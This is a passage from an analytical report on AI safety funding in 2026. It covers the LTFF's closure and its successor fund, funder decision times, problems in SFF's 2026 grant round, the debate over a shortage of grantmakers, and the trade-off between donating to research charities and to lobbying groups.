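The LTFF had been making the kinds of grants Todd described since 2017. In late 2024 one of its managers appealed to donors on similar grounds. The manager wrote that most major funders would not make grants below the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that others took applications only at certain times or wanted a long track record. The LTFF took applications all year. It helped people change careers, supported researchers independent of AI companies, and considered odd projects that might embarrass a more cautious funder. Usually, more than two-thirds of each cohort at MATS, a research training programme, applied to the LTFF.

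The manager calculated that $1 million would pay for about ten years of one person's work, and thought the fund needed well over that each year. The manager also doubted that anyone would soon replace the fund, because earlier attempts had often shut down early or covered only part of its work.

The LTFF gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, usually in 100 to 200 grants. It gave $1.2 million in 20 grants in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

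A lack of money does not seem to explain the closure, since the fund still had about $3.7 million, three times what it had given in 2025. In *Closing the LTFF*, Caleb Parikh (2026) explained that he and the other managers had found work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants that most excited him went to individuals, companies or work close to policy. These took disproportionate time and created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. To suit the charity, he had started to limit which grants he would consider. He also noted that other funders had since set up large programmes for small grants.

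A donor who gave to the LTFF in its last years may therefore have added to a balance that its managers had little time to spend. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and began with about $1 million. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs, and that open applications bring in ideas no funder would have thought to request. The fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. It had not published any grants by November 1.

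In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can (2026) said it could not judge the new fund by its evaluation of the LTFF, because the team and scope had changed. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund is closing too, so smaller donors have lost two established options at about the same time. They could choose projects themselves, but the Transformative AI Fund warns that individuals mostly hear about organisations with communications staff, which tend to need the money least. It makes an exception for donors who know the field well.

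### Whether smaller funders are faster

Smaller funders are often, but not always, faster. Most of these times come from the funders, and the last is how long the 2026 round actually took.

| Programme | Time to a decision |
|---|---|
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | About 5 days on average |
| Manifund, Falcon Fund | About a week |
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | 12 days on average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 21 days for a decision or an invitation to a call |
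| BlueDot, Seed Grants | About 4 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks, currently longer |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls | Up to 3 months |
| SFF, 2026 main round | About 5 months |

These programmes handle very different requests. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* page lists 1,359 grants worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200, and a mistaken grant of that size costs little. Coefficient can also move quickly on a large grant, as it did for Tsimerman's institute. *Find funding fast*, a 2026 post from Manifund, recommends both AISTOF and BlueDot for speed. Manifund has seen how AISTOF works, but it also benefits when AISTOF gives through its platform.

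SFF gives far less than Coefficient, yet it was the slowest funder in the table. Applications for its 2026 main round closed on April 22, and it published its recommendations on September 30. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the recommenders, described the round in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to look over 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each one. The software sometimes deleted their work. The applications were so long that Stein-Perlman thought he had read none in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries.

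He also saw recommenders enter values that did not match their opinions. One experienced recommender's entries implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after he objected. A colleague who thought they might be that recommender replied that the figure made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of his criticism.

SFF's operator replied that the round had drawn about 200 proposals, up from 120 the year before, and that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50. It also said that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants received money months before the main decisions. Stein-Perlman himself thought that SFF did much more good than harm, and guessed that its grants achieved over half of what a better process could with the same budget.

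A dispute over who could block a grant added to the confusion. SFF's operator asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), early messages wrongly described the panel as able to veto grants, when the operator made the decision itself. The operator's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake and acknowledged that the operator had not processed some grants that SFF's evaluators recommended. Only four panel members agreed to be named. SFF's grants list shows that three of them received grants in the same round, so they may have been assessing competitors for the same money.

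How quickly a fund makes grants probably depends more on how many people must agree than on the fund's size. An SFF grant in 2026 involved recommenders, donors and an operator that could refuse to process it, whereas Zhang decides alone.

### Whether grantmakers are scarcer than money

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who manages one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the field was short of people to assess and create projects. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit unspent for another year. On this view, small donors who find and vet projects contribute something beyond their money.

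As evidence, his colleague Julian Hazell had reported that Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year and its grants grew almost as fast, while Coefficient judged that each dollar achieved about as much as before. If that judgement is right, the smaller team had been leaving good projects unfunded.

The writer Scott Alexander asked why good organisations were still short of money. He named five that he thought could use an extra $10 million: the research groups Palisade, Apollo and METR, along with MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He pointed out that SFF hired people like him for a month or two, and that they used common sense to move millions of dollars to such groups. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this worked, and that otherwise SFF was doing harm and should stop.

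Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons why an organisation Coefficient liked might still have room for more money:

- It wants to rely less on Coefficient, and other money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient cannot reassess every grantee every few months.
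- It is waiting for a review that Coefficient has no staff to carry out soon.

He added that much of his new staff's time would go into planning and recruiting founders, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

His reply leaves considerable room for smaller donors. Only the second reason is a judgement that the extra money would achieve too little. In the first case the money has to come from someone else, and in the third and fourth another donor could act while Coefficient was busy. Julia Wise, another commenter, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year, so they were hardly neglected. In September SFF recommended about $3.7 million for four of them, not counting further amounts it lists separately, and nothing for MATS.

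Other commenters doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch, who leads the Falcon Fund, estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 assessed grants, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. He thought one person should be able to handle more than that, especially since many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was too low and that the count should include people who would join the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch was not convinced, and replied that if money was plentiful and good projects were few, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

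Aaron Scher took this further in July. He agreed that money was plentiful and strong applicants scarce, but said that hiring more grantmakers would help only if they could create good organisations by recruiting founders. He had seen no evidence strong enough to show this. Muehlhauser had reported strong success with this approach but gave no results outsiders could check.

Coefficient extended its application deadline because too few people had applied, but more than 1,500 eventually did, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted in June. Muehlhauser explained that few candidates meet Coefficient's standard and that managers have little time to train the rest. A commenter replied that this seemed a weak reason to leave millions unspent. By mid-October Coefficient had no open roles. Parikh did not think that time for evaluation was the main obstacle to spending billions well.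 He thought the field more often failed to notice important ideas and act on them.

Judging by staff numbers, a small fund can give away money with very few people. Coefficient expects to give $1 billion in 2026 with about 75 staff working on AI safety, or about $13 million per person. AISTOF expects to give $40 million with about one person, which is three times as much per person. Much of that difference depends on how Manifund made its estimates. It included part of Coefficient's operations, communications and partnerships staff in the 75. If only the 43 people on AI teams are counted, Coefficient would give about $23 million per person. On Trace's lower estimate of AISTOF's giving, Zhang would give $25 million, almost the same amount.

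The ratio also leaves out a lot of work. Coefficient's staff advise other donors and help start organisations, and some of the money they influence never appears in Coefficient's total. AISTOF can rely on others, as it did when it put money into the Alignment Project. Larger grants also raise the ratio, because a $1 million grant rarely takes a hundred times as much work as a $10,000 one. Neither figure measures how good the grants were.

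### Research charities and lobbying groups

In *Stop donating to AI safety research*, Sophie Kim (2026) accepted that individual donors could fill gaps but thought many were giving to the wrong organisations. She argued that research charities had plenty of money, while groups that lobby for AI safety laws had very little. She added that companies could ignore safety research unless a law made them use it.

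Under US tax law, a 501(c)(3) charity can do only limited lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns, but donors can deduct their gifts. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby without limit and take some part in politics, as long as its main purpose is social welfare, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations can give to 501(c)(4) groups only under burdensome rules, so most don't. Kim concluded that individuals were best placed to support these groups.

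She calculated what losing the deduction costs a donor. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. Under rules that took effect in 2026, the first 0.5% of income, or $25,000, earns no deduction. The other $975,000 saves tax at 35%, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. A gift to a lobbying group isn't deductible, so the same money would give the group only $658,750, and it would have to achieve about 1.5 times as much per dollar to be the better choice. Someone who gives less than 0.5% of their income gets no deduction either way. Gifts of shares and state taxes change these figures.

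Kim's evidence for the imbalance is weaker than it first appears. She compared grants of about $30 million to the research group FAR.AI and almost $40 million to MATS with the $310,000 that, by her account, the largest AI safety lobbying group spent on federal lobbying in 2025. But the grants are income, and the lobbying figure covers only one kind of spending. She also put the AI industry's lobbying at more than $100 million, but much of that probably had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. One of the groups she recommended had already received $20 million from Anthropic. Alexander thought MATS was among the organisations that could use more money.

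A commenter named Michael thought Kim had drawn the line in the wrong place, because charities can campaign too. He said that PauseAI, Palisade and Lightcone were all short of money because most large funders disliked advocacy about extinction risk. Kim agreed that the difference between research and advocacy mattered more than tax status, but still thought the shortage was worst among lobbying groups. According to Stein-Perlman, SFF had tried rules meant to stop advocacy projects from taking a large share of its money, which gives Michael some support.

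Michael had also said that the shortage might not last another year. In September SFF recommended at least $6.5 million for PauseAI Global, Palisade and Lightcone. About $3 million of that was Moskovitz's money for Lightcone, which his own foundation had earlier stopped funding. The three charities are probably less short of money than they were, but SFF's grants do not show whether the same is true of lobbying groups.

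Small donors can't always act on Kim's advice, because ControlAI, one of the groups she recommended, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. Stein-Perlman went further than Kim in October 2025, writing in the forum thread *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* that some donations to politicians and political action committees seemed five times as effective as donations to the best lobbying groups. He offered to advise US permanent residents who wanted to give at least $20,000 and did not mind their names becoming public. He published no calculation for the factor of five, and Kim repeated it without checking it.
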